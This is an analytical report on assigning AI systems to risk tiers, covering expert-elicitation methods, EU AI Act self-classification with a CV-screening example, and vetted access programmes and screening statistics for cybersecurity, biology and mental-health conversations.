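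Counts of serious incidents make poor seed questions because most deployments have had none. An expert who thinks zero is the most likely answer can't give three different percentiles around it without using fractions of an incident. Hemming and colleagues had this problem with counts on the Great Barrier Reef and advise against such questions. It is better to ask about something common, such as the number of complaints or overturned decisions, or about the total number of incidents across many deployments.

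A single weight for each expert is also too crude for the office's estimate, which requires knowledge of both the model and the caseworkers. Hanea and Nane suggest balancing the seed questions between subjects or, if there is enough money, running separate panels. The office could similarly calculate one set of weights for the model's error rate and another for the caseworkers' check.

### Evidence that weighting helps

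Weights are worth calculating only if experts differ in how well they judge uncertainty, and they differ widely. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 studies that used the classical model between 2006 and 2015. In a later set of 49 studies, which includes those 33, only 140 of 530 experts passed the test for statistical accuracy, which about 95% of perfectly calibrated experts would pass.

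Performance weighting is useful only if weights set on some questions improve the answers to others. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) tested this on the 49 studies, which had 580 seed questions in total. In a study with ten seed questions, they calculated the weights from eight and scored the combined answers to the other two, then repeated this for all 45 possible pairs. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur about twice in ten million tries.

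Performance weighting scored higher overall than equal weighting because its answers were narrower, and the gain in information outweighed a slight loss in calibration. Its calibration score on the held-out questions averaged 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weighting. Both scores are good, since a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. But an office trying not to miss a high-risk case may want calibration to count for more than it does in this scoring, because a distribution that is too narrow can give too little probability to a very bad year.

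Earlier tests had mixed results. Colson and Cooke describe one by Robert Clemen in which performance weighting did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Another, by Lin and Cheng, found no significant difference across 40 studies. Both tests left out one seed question at a time, which Colson and Cooke argue is unfair to performance weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The two experts deserve equal weight. But if the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the combined forecast gives the omitted tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head has the reverse effect. The objection is convincing, though it doesn't show what a fairer test of the same studies would have found.

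Cooke and colleagues also checked whether differences between experts might be noise. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel 1,000 times, which breaks any link between one person's answers. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average calibration should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in only two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that the differences could still be noise in about a fifth of the studies. But the shuffling can't separate lasting skill from a good or bad day, since either would affect all of a person's answers in one session.

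The weights can be very unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When the analysts scored the experts on different sets of 13 of those questions, eight experts received weight on at least one set. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the set. The evidence therefore supports the method more strongly than it supports any particular set of weights.

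Cooke and his collaborators produced most of this evidence, and none of the subjects they name is much like an AI deployment. Hemming and colleagues provided a more independent check by applying the classical model to the reef forecasts of 58 people in eight groups. Performance weighting and equal weighting were about equally well calibrated, and performance weighting usually gave narrower ranges. They scored both methods on the questions used to set the weights, which should have favoured performance weighting, so the gain on new questions might be smaller.

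### Why averaging percentiles misleads

Whatever the weights, the easy way to combine the experts' ranges is to average the low numbers, the best guesses and the high numbers separately, as users of the IDEA protocol commonly do. Cooke and colleagues show the problem with an example in which one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11. The averaged range is 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the truth to be, and it is as narrow as if the two had agreed.

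The alternative is to average probabilities. For any value, the analyst averages the experts' probabilities that the truth is below it. The combined distribution then has about 45% of its probability between 0 and 1 and about 45% between 10 and 11. Its spread reflects both the experts' own uncertainty and the distance between their estimates. Cooke (2022) proves in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the spread of averaged percentiles does not depend on that distance. In the 49 studies, averaged percentiles failed the calibration test 28 times. Averaged probabilities failed twice with equal weights and three times with performance weights.

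Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler defend averaging percentiles in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013). Averaging percentiles gives the same mean as averaging probabilities but always a narrower distribution, which can make a better forecast. They tested the idea on professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation. It may well suit panels that broadly agree and give ranges that are too wide. But when a panel is assigning a tier, disagreement about the worst case is often its most important finding, and averaging percentiles removes that disagreement.

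Averaging only the experts' best guesses has a similar weakness. Cooke and colleagues describe 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. A few very high guesses pulled the average of their best guesses up to 533, while the midpoints of the combined distributions were close to 200. Cooke (2026) concludes in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that analysts shouldn't combine best guesses of quantities at all, and that adding experts makes such averages worse. This doesn't apply to yes-or-no events, for which averaging the experts' probabilities is the right method.

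### The case for equal weights

Equal weighting takes almost no work. Performance weighting requires somebody to find 10 or 15 good seed questions, get experts to answer them and explain the scoring to whoever signs off the tier. Cooke and colleagues, who strongly favour it, admit that the hardest part is finding an analyst who knows enough statistics to run it.

Seed questions are also scarce. Hemming and colleagues struggled to write questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers they could check within three to six months, although scientists monitor the reef closely. There is far less data on a new kind of AI deployment, so the organiser would probably have to use questions about older models or other organisations. Nobody knows how different seed questions can be from the real question before the weights become meaningless. For example, an expert may be well calibrated about last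 year's complaints but not about a system that no council has used before.

Weighting experts by their performance on seed questions does not always improve on equal weighting. In one of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, equal weighting did better no matter how they divided the seed questions. Neither the number of experts nor the number of seed questions predicted which studies would benefit from performance weighting. The best predictor was how well calibrated the panel's best expert was, which an organiser learns only after asking the seed questions. If every expert does very badly, Hanea and Nane recommend equal weights, because performance weighting may give all the weight to the least bad of them.

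For a single deployment of moderate importance, equal weights are probably the sensible default, with a few seed questions to identify anyone who is wildly overconfident. A regulator or large developer that assesses dozens of similar deployments is better placed to use performance weights, because it can reuse seed questions across panels and draw new ones from each audited case. Any assessor could calculate the tier both ways to check whether the choice of weights affects the result.

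### From a distribution to a tier

The high tier for the drafting system starts at a loss of $500,000 a year, which at $900 each means more than 555 wrong refusals. Suppose three members of the panel give these invented percentiles for the number of wrong refusals that will reach claimants:

| | 5th | 50th | 95th | Chance of more than 555 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 100 | 180 | 300 | 3% |
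| Supervisor | 150 | 280 | 450 | 4% |
| Caseworker | 250 | 450 | 800 | 36% |
| Averaged probabilities | 109 | 281 | 743 | 14% |
| Averaged percentiles | 167 | 303 | 517 | 4% |

The mean of the combined distribution is about 330 wrong refusals, a loss of $297,000. Both this mean and every expert's best guess are well below the boundary, so an office that looked only at averages would choose the low tier.

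But the two errors aren't equally bad. If missing a high-risk case is *k* times as bad as over-classifying a low-risk one, the earlier cut-off of *O*/(*O* + *M*) becomes 1/(1 + *k*). At *k* = 19, the high tier is the better choice whenever a case has more than a 5% chance of belonging there. The panel's 14% is almost three times that, so the drafting system goes in the high tier. Averaging percentiles would have put it in the low tier, because averaging almost eliminates the caseworker's worst case.

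The tier depends on *k*. With the same panel, the low tier would be right if a miss were only five times as bad as a false alarm, since the cut-off would be about 17%. Whoever sets *k* should do so before seeing any estimates, because otherwise a manager who wants a particular tier can pick the ratio that produces it. Some AI developers avoid the calculation by applying stricter safeguards whenever they can't rule out a danger, which amounts to choosing a very large *k*.

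The weights can decide the tier too. If the engineer and the supervisor share the remaining weight equally, the caseworker needs just over 5% of it to keep the system in the high tier. A caseworker whose seed answers had fallen 3, 2, 2, 3 might well get less. This is a good reason to settle the seed questions and the weighting method before anyone answers.

With a cut-off as low as 5%, the result also depends on a part of the distribution that the experts never described. The engineer put the 95th percentile at 300 but did not say how the remaining 5% is spread above that. The 3% in the table comes from the analyst's convention of spreading that 5% evenly up to the end of the span, which is 870 here. At *k* = 99, where the cut-off is 1%, that convention alone would put the engineer's own estimate in the high tier. The office should therefore also ask each expert directly for the chance of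 more than 555 wrong refusals, and average those answers. Scoring such probabilities takes many more seed questions than scoring percentiles.

Another limitation of the rule is that it treats 556 wrong refusals and 5,000 as the same mistake. If the damage could be far above the boundary, the office should use the whole distribution to compare the cost of the high tier's safeguards with the average harm they would prevent. The cut-off already allows for the uncertainty the experts stated, so any extra safety buffer should cover only what they are likely to have missed. Some buffer is still reasonable because most experts' ranges are too narrow.

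### Recording dissent

Nobody on the panel believes the combined estimate of 14%. Two members think the chance is tiny, and one thinks it is more than a third. Cooke notes that some researchers would not combine experts' distributions unless a policy decision required it. Assigning a tier does require it, but the office can keep the separate answers on file with the combined one.

A useful record includes each person's numbers and reasons, under a code name if necessary, along with the weights, the value of *k* and who chose it. It also states whether leaving out any one person would change the tier. For the drafting system, it might read: "The tier is high at *k* = 19. The combined chance of more than 555 wrong refusals is 14%, from individual answers of 3%, 4% and 36%. Without the caseworker's 36%, the tier would be low. The caseworker expects staff to stop reading drafts closely within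 six months, and the others disagree. We will test this in June by putting deliberate errors in drafts." The next reviewer can then see what people disagreed about and which measurement could settle it.

A unanimous panel needs the same test. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 40 panels of at least ten experts and found that agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. Experts who agreed more with their colleagues about where the truth might lie tended to be better calibrated in panels that were accurate overall, but worse calibrated in inaccurate ones. If the caseworker had also answered 3%, the system would have gone into the low tier, and the office would still need to check in June whether anyone was reading the drafts.

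## Having practitioners classify their own use cases

The benefits office needed a panel, several weeks and a fair amount of arithmetic to put one drafting system in a tier. A large company may run hundreds of AI systems and won't convene a panel for each, so it usually gives a form to whoever builds or buys the system. The EU's AI Act depends on this kind of self-classification. It leaves the decision to the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or uses it under its own name. The provider chooses the tier mostly by deciding whether the system's purpose matches a description in the law, and doesn't have to estimate a probability of harm.

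### Two routes into the high tier

Article 6 of the AI Act sets out two routes to a "high-risk" classification, as shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text as amended in July 2026.

The Act classes some systems as high-risk because of product safety law. A system falls into this group if it is a product, or a safety component of one, covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Annex I laws cover lifts, toys and medical devices, among other products. Software that stops a lift from moving with its doors open would probably qualify, but software that only shortens the wait would not, unless its failure would endanger somebody.

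Legislators added that distinction because they thought the old definition of "safety component" could cover too many systems. In the recitals to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they explain that a component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Classification therefore depends largely on the provider's stated intention, although somebody still has to judge what would happen if the component failed.

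The other route is a list of uses in Annex III. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* gives its eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The listed uses include recruitment and deciding who qualifies for public benefits.

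Under Article 6(3), a system on the list can still stay out of the high tier if its provider intends it for one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of something a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment that somebody else will make

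None of these exempts a listed system that profiles people, which is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their job performance. Data Protection Report gives the example of a system that compares a recruiter's decisions with the same recruiter's earlier ones. This system is profiling the recruiter if it takes their personal characteristics into account, even if it might otherwise count as pattern detection.

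Before the system goes on the market, a provider that claims the exemption must record why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition it meets and why, and why it doesn't profile anyone. The provider must also enter the system in an EU database and show national authorities the record if they ask. The Commission had wanted to drop the registration duty as too burdensome, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026), a law firm briefing on the original proposal. The final law keeps the duty but requires less information.

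These duties have a large gap because they apply only to a provider that accepts its system is on the Annex III list and claims an exemption. A provider that decides, rightly or wrongly, that its system isn't on the list doesn't have to document that decision or register the system, so a careless mistake at this step will be harder to trace than a wrongly claimed exemption.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

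The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. It was still a draft in late July, when Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reported that the separate transparency guidelines were final. No final version of the high-risk guidelines appears to have followed by early December. The draft isn't binding, but Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) predicts that national authorities will use it as a benchmark.

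The Commission's most useful clarification is that a provider can't lower the tier by promising that a person will check every output, because the check doesn't change what the system is for. Otherwise, a caseworker's check could justify a low tier that doesn't require the check. The clarification also means that the benefits office's drafting system would almost certainly be high-risk in the EU, whatever the panel thought about the number of wrong refusals.

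It is less settled how much judgement the exemption leaves. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, read it as requiring a concrete assessment of risk, with the four conditions as signs that the risk is low. The Commission appears to treat the four conditions as the only ones. It wants providers to read them narrowly, but it asks for no further risk assessment once a system meets one. The Commission's reading would make tiers more predictable but tie them less closely to expected harm.

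Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a briefing from 20 November, confirms that providers have until 2 December 2027 to prepare for the high-risk rules on Annex III uses, and until 2 August 2028 for those on regulated products. The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026. The new dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. A system on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, which gives its maker a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes.

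### One CV-screening tool, question by question

Suppose a small firm wants to classify its software, which copies applicants' qualifications and employment dates from their CVs into a table and scores how well each applicant fits the job. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) built a web tool that turns the Act into a decision tree, with questions in a sensible order.

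1. Does the Act apply? It does if the firm sells the software in the EU, or if a customer uses the scores there. A firm in Boston that scores applicants for an office in Amsterdam is covered.
2. Is it an AI system? A model that infers a score from a CV is one. A filter that only searches for the words "forklift licence" probably isn't, because it follows a fixed rule.
3. Is the practice banned? Scoring CVs isn't, but the firm should ask a lawyer before adding a feature that reads emotions from interview videos, since the Act bans most emotion recognition at work.
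4. Is it part of a regulated product? No.
5. Is the use in Annex III? Yes, under employment.
6. Does an exemption apply? Copying dates into a table might count as a narrow procedural task. Scoring applicants doesn't.
7. Does it profile people? Yes, because a score for fit evaluates the applicant. This would settle the matter even if the firm had found an exemption.
8. Do any transparency duties apply as well? They would if the software also chatted with applicants, who would have to be told that they were talking to a machine.

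The tool is high-risk. The firm could remove the score and sell only the part that fills in the table, since the Commission's draft includes CV parsers among the systems that can use the exemption. But the exemption would be easy to lose, because a system's intended purpose under the law depends on its sales material as well as its instructions. Advertising the parser as a way to "find your best candidates" would undermine the firm's claim. Selling the parser alongside a separate ranking agent wouldn't work either, because, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains, the Commission would assess linked systems as a whole if their combined output materially influences a decision about a person.

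A customer can also change the tier without telling the firm. A recruiter who probably doesn't know Article 6's classification rules might paste the parser's table into a general-purpose assistant and ask for the ten best applicants. The recruiter's employer may then itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow.

These questions don't cover how often the parser is wrong. If it lost the degrees of 3% of 20,000 applicants, 600 people would look less qualified than they are, and the firm could probably still claim the exemption. The firm can use the tree to find its legal tier, but it would also need an error rate to know the expected harm.

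### What practitioners found difficult

Schnitzer and colleagues tested their tool with 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven classified a real project while at least two researchers watched. The projects included software for detecting fights in video from trains and an assistant that suggests changes to legal clauses. The other 67 then used an improved version on their own, while the tool logged their clicks.

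Ten of the eleven answered a follow-up questionnaire, and half of those who gave an opinion felt confident using the tool unaided. That share may be too high, because the researchers had explained some of the questions when people asked. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them named the one about regulated products. That question is hard because Annex I lists 20 laws, and the user has to know which of them cover the product and when each requires an outside assessment. Knowing one of those laws can also mislead the user, since the EU's machinery rules define "safety component" differently from the AI Act.

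Several people in the observed group made mistakes about banned practices. They considered how somebody might misuse the system, when the tool's questions were about its intended use. Conscientious engineers naturally think about misuse, but here it led to wrong tiers.

Only six of the 67, about 9%, opened the contact details of an expert. Yet of all the statements in the questionnaire, respondents agreed most strongly that such a contact was helpful. Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that people value an expert when they need one and otherwise don't care. But someone who has misread a question may not know that they need help, so an organisation that waits for its staff to ask may hear only from those who noticed a problem. Definitions and worked examples were much more popular than the expert, while links to the text of the law helped least.

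The study measured people's experience and confidence, but not whether they chose the right tier. The researchers saw some misclassifications but didn't publish a count, so it's unclear whether the half who felt confident were right.

### How often the tier is right

A smaller experiment did check answers. In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024) asked 16 people who worked with AI, seven of them with a legal background, to sort eight descriptions of systems into four tiers, using a draft of the Act. Each person classified four systems using only the relevant parts of the draft, and the other four with a decision tree. The researchers scored accuracy only on the four obvious cases, which the draft itself settled.

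| Correct answers on obvious cases | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Legal background | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 11 of 14 (78.6%) |
| No legal background | 11 of 18 (61.1%) | 12 of 18 (66.7%) |
| Everyone | 21 of 32 (65.6%) | 23 of 32 (71.9%) |

Hanif and colleagues conclude that the tree increases accuracy, but the improvement was only two answers out of 32, which could easily be luck. The low accuracy without the tree is more informative. People who worked in the field got about a third of the easy cases wrong, even with the relevant articles in front of them, and the lawyers got more than a quarter wrong. The final Act differs from the draft and the sample is tiny, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to today's providers, but it would be rash to assume that a typical project manager does much better.

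The harder cases had no agreed answer to score against, but the researchers could measure how much people agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on these cases fell from 0.23 without the tree to 0.09 with it. On the obvious cases, it rose from 0.32 to 0.44. One hard case was a system that detects a truck driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going. Some people thought it should be banned because it pushes drivers past their limits, and others thought it was high-risk but useful.

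The design of the tree probably contributed. Its first question was whether the system could cause significant harm to fundamental rights and EU values, which is roughly what people disagreed about. Even on an obvious case, a system that recognises patients' emotions, nearly half of those using the tree chose too low a tier because they thought a tool meant to help patients wouldn't seriously breach anyone's rights. A decision tree helps when its questions, such as "Does the software give each applicant a score?", are easier to answer than the one it replaces.

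People who build systems may also consider them less risky than their legal tier implies. *ExploreGen* (Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2024) had the language model GPT-4 invent uses for facial recognition and assign each a tier under the Act. The model classed more than half as high-risk or banned. Twelve developers who didn't see those tiers rated most of the uses as only slightly risky for society. They were giving their own opinion rather than applying the Act, so they weren't necessarily wrong about the law. But a developer who already thinks a use is only slightly risky is likely to be persuaded that an exemption applies.

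Thirteen compliance specialists in the same project judged 94.5% of the tiers GPT-4 assigned to be correct. This figure isn't comparable with the much lower human scores in the Dutch experiment, because the specialists were reviewing answers they had been given. It is easier to agree with a plausible answer than to produce the same one independently. A company could still use a current model as a cheap second opinion. If the model and the project manager put a system in different tiers, a lawyer should review the system.

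Some systems don't clearly belong in any one tier. Hanif and colleagues cite an analysis by the Initiative for Applied Artificial Intelligence, a German organisation, in which about 40% of companies' AI systems were hard to classify. That analysis predates the final Act, and the Commission's examples should have reduced the share since. More training for project managers won't help much with the systems that remain unclear, because the rules themselves are unclear.

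### Checking the provider's answer

Self-classification requires few resources, and the people doing it know what the system does. They can also classify the system early, while the design is still easy to change. An outsider has to learn what the system does from documents that the provider wrote.

The provider also has an interest in the answer. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a provider adjusts whatever the assessment measures until the system falls into a lower tier. They argue that this is more likely if providers choose their own method of measuring risk, and they point out that the Commission has not prescribed one. They make a legal argument about incentives and give no data on how often risk hacking happens. As the parser example shows, it can be hard to distinguish from good behaviour. A firm that removes its score to escape the high tier may have made the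 product safer, or it may have moved the score into another product.

Authorities could learn how common false exemption claims are by inspecting a sample. They can't yet do this under the AI Act, because providers have no duty to register an exemption until December 2027.

Having outsiders classify every system would remove most of the conflict of interest, but Europe's record so far suggests it would be very slow. National authorities were late getting organised. According to the European Parliament, the bodies writing technical standards for high-risk systems missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. A regulator that had to approve the tier of every CV parser would have little time left for the systems that rank people.

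A reasonable compromise is to let providers classify their own systems and have an independent reviewer recheck a random sample of those in the low tier. The high tier needs less rechecking because its systems get examined anyway. Suppose a company has put 200 systems in the low tier, and a reviewer from outside the project teams rechecks 30 and finds three mistakes. The best estimate is that 20 of the 200 (10%) are misclassified, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%. Even 2% would mean about four missed high-risk systems, which is enough to justify checking more.

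The sample has to include systems whose owners thought the high-risk list was irrelevant, as well as those whose owners claimed an exemption. A company can find these systems in its purchasing records or its list of software accounts. This is harder for a national authority because nobody registers the systems thought to be off the list, but it could start with what suppliers advertise to recruiters.

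### Which questions need a specialist

Schnitzer and colleagues found that accurate classification requires legal, technical and domain knowledge. Few project managers have all three, but answering most of the questions requires only one or two.

| Question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the system infer its output or follow fixed rules? | Engineer |
| Which product laws apply, and do they require an outside assessment? | Lawyer who knows that product sector |
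| Would a failure endanger anyone? | Engineer and safety specialist |
| Does the intended purpose match a use in Annex III? | Lawyer, from a description by the product's owner |
| Does the system evaluate people? | Engineer for what it computes, privacy lawyer for whether that is profiling |
| Does the output influence the final decision? | Someone who makes such decisions, such as a recruiter or caseworker |

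The last question is the easiest to put to the wrong person. An engineer may sincerely describe a table of qualifications as preparation for the recruiter's own assessment, but a recruiter with one afternoon to read 400 applications knows that nobody will open the CVs of people whose degree column is blank.

The project's owner should write a shared description of the system's inputs and outputs, who uses it and for what. People in the observed group were more confident when these facts were clear, and they struggled with systems that were unfinished or had many functions. For such systems, the owner can classify each planned use separately and apply the highest tier until the plans are final. A lawyer can often deal with the legal questions quickly given a good one-page description, but can't classify a system described only as "an AI tool for HR".

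## Sorting users by risk

A recruitment tool falls into the same legal category whoever runs it. The user matters much more for a model that finds security holes. A hospital's security team trying to close a hole in the hospital's network could send the model the same request as an extortionist trying to get in.

Developers sort users as well as systems by risk, but "high-risk user" can mean either someone who might use the system to harm others or someone the system might harm, such as a child or a person in a suicidal crisis. A developer should withhold help from a user it suspects of planning an attack, but withholding help from someone in distress could itself harm them. Assessing these two risks also requires different experts, and some users belong in both groups.

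### Vetted access in cybersecurity

Anthropic and OpenAI make their public models refuse some security work by default, but relax the refusals for people they have vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming weaknesses | Individuals and organisations | No default limit |
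| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, including writing the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 |

All applicants describe their work. Individuals show government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations give a legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access requires more evidence. A small testing firm without industry accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised qualifications, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

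Anthropic's software keeps a workspace inactive until certain security settings are correct, but the company asks only for an attestation for staff background checks. Nothing in the process measures users' intentions directly. Identity checks mainly make people accountable, because someone who has shown a passport is easier to find afterwards and has more to lose.

OpenAI's equivalent programme, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for advanced, authorised security assessments. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that they must pass a government ID check and protect their account with a physical security key. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Counting that wider benefit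 is defensible, but it means that the tier isn't purely an estimate of risk and that two equally trustworthy applicants could get different answers.

The effect of a user's tier also depends on the model's tier. Blue users get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra applies its standard safeguards to them and relaxes those safeguards only with Red approval.

The companies make most of these decisions themselves. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, and it reviews every Specialized application with the US government. An earlier version of its terms, from October, listed reasons it might reject an organisation. Anthropic considered whether a government could compel access to the model, and was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It could therefore refuse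 an organisation because of its country or customers, even if the organisation had done nothing wrong.

Access is easy to withdraw. Anthropic can narrow or end it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Under OpenAI's terms as of August 2026, a customer guaranteed that its application was true and had to report any material change, and OpenAI could suspend access without a refund.

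The checks can also go wrong. OpenAI discovered a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected Blue accounts and apologised. It invited those users to apply again, without promising to approve them. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or give details of the checks. Secrecy makes the checks harder to game, but it also means honest applicants may not know what to correct.

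### Vetted access in biology

Biology programmes rely more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The form also covers channels for reporting misconduct, controls on insider risk and a named person who oversees access. The institution must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

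The insider controls are justified because a scientific post gives someone a plausible reason to ask about dangerous biology but doesn't show that the person is harmless. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

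OpenAI also has a specialised family of models for the life sciences, with two access tiers. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and Research covers frontier biology. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, Discovery users get less capable models and stricter monitoring than Research users. Approval for one laboratory doesn't extend to everyone with an email address from the same university.

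Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for access to Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model is the same underlying model as the public Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit its performance in risky areas. Vetting a user here therefore means choosing a deployment, because the user's tier determines which safeguards apply.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how accurate the vetting is. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks are not expected to prevent all misuse. Neither company's programme terms state how many approved users later misused their access, how many rejected applicants had honest purposes, or how often two reviewers would reach the same decision. The companies could easily measure agreement between reviewers by giving some applications to two reviewers separately.

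The closest public figure is about the safeguards rather than the vetting. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that its newest cyber safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests than before. Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate, so this could be a fall from 10% to 4% or from 1% to 0.4%. Part of the improvement also came from a rule change that now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities.

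### Why most flags are wrong

When harmful users are rare, even a very accurate screen flags mostly harmless ones. Suppose one user in 10,000 is harmful, and a screen catches 95% of harmful users while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The table shows the results for a million users, first with that screen alone and then with a second, independent check of everyone it flagged, with the same error rates.

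| | Harmful users | Other users | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 999,900 | |
| Flagged by the first check | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both checks | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The first check is 95 times as likely to flag a harmful user as a harmless one (95% divided by 1%), so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 95. The odds started at 1 to 9,999, so one flag raises them to only about 1 to 105. A flag from the second check multiplies them by 95 again, which makes them nearly even.

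Requiring two checks to agree works only if they make mistakes for different reasons. One classifier may flag a crime novelist's questions about poison, and a second classifier reading the same messages will probably make the same mistake. If the second check repeated 30% of the first one's false alarms, about 3,000 innocent people would remain flagged alongside the 90 harmful ones, and only 3% of flags would be right. Different evidence, such as a publisher's contract, would be a better second check than another reading of the messages. Requiring agreement also misses ten harmful users instead of five.

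Excluding users automatically after their first flag would shut out 9,999 innocent people to stop 95 harmful ones. This is worthwhile under the cut-off rule for tiers only if missing a harmful user is more than about 105 times as bad as excluding an innocent one. Many people would accept that ratio for biological weapons, but hardly anyone would accept it for spam.

Human review is usually better because a reviewer can look at the context and ask the user for an explanation. At ten minutes each, the 10,094 people flagged by the first check would take one reviewer about 1,700 hours, or roughly a working year. The 190 flagged by both checks would take about 32 hours. A reviewer who sees a hundred innocent people for every harmful one may also stop reviewing cases carefully, so the second check can also improve the quality of the review.

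A developer can also restrict individual requests and leave the user's account alone. In August 2026, Fable 5 handed biology requests that might have harmful uses to another model, Opus 5. This is much milder than a ban, and a developer can do it without waiting for a reviewer. But Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledged that the practice left Fable unusable for professional biology research, which is one reason to have vetted access.

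The people who apply for vetted access aren't a random sample of users, so the share of them who are harmful may be far from one in 10,000. If it were one in 100, about 49% of the applicants flagged by the same screen would be harmful. If it were one in 100,000, only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be. The companies' terms don't include an estimate of this share. Without one, even a published catch rate of 95% would be little help in judging whether a particular rejected applicant was harmful.

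### Clinicians and conversations about a crisis

A developer has to recognise users who might come to harm by signs in what they write, because identity documents don't help with this. Clinicians can help to define those signs.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published by OpenAI in October 2025, describes work with more than 170 clinicians from its network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what a sensitive conversation looks like and how a model should and shouldn't respond, and outside mental health experts reviewed its definitions. Clinicians wrote ideal answers and rated the models' answers. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations.

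The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. This is less agreement than it seems, because two people who guess will also agree often. If half the responses were desirable, two guessers would agree 50% of the time, and 74% agreement would score 0.48 after correcting for chance. If 80% were desirable, two people who guessed "desirable" 80% of the time would agree 68% of the time, and the same 74% would score only 0.19.

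These figures also concern the model's answers, not the users. Clinicians can agree that a user is suicidal and still disagree about the best reply. OpenAI did not publish how often clinicians agreed that a user was in crisis, the judgement that would place the user in a tier.

OpenAI estimated how common such conversations were among its users in a given week:

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
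|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The last column uses the number of weekly users that OpenAI announced that month. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can considerably change figures for something this rare. For example, suppose 0.05% of users truly showed suicidal intent, and a classifier caught nearly all of them but also wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the others. It would report about 0.15%, and two-thirds of the users it flagged would be false positives. The publication gave no error rates that would rule this out.

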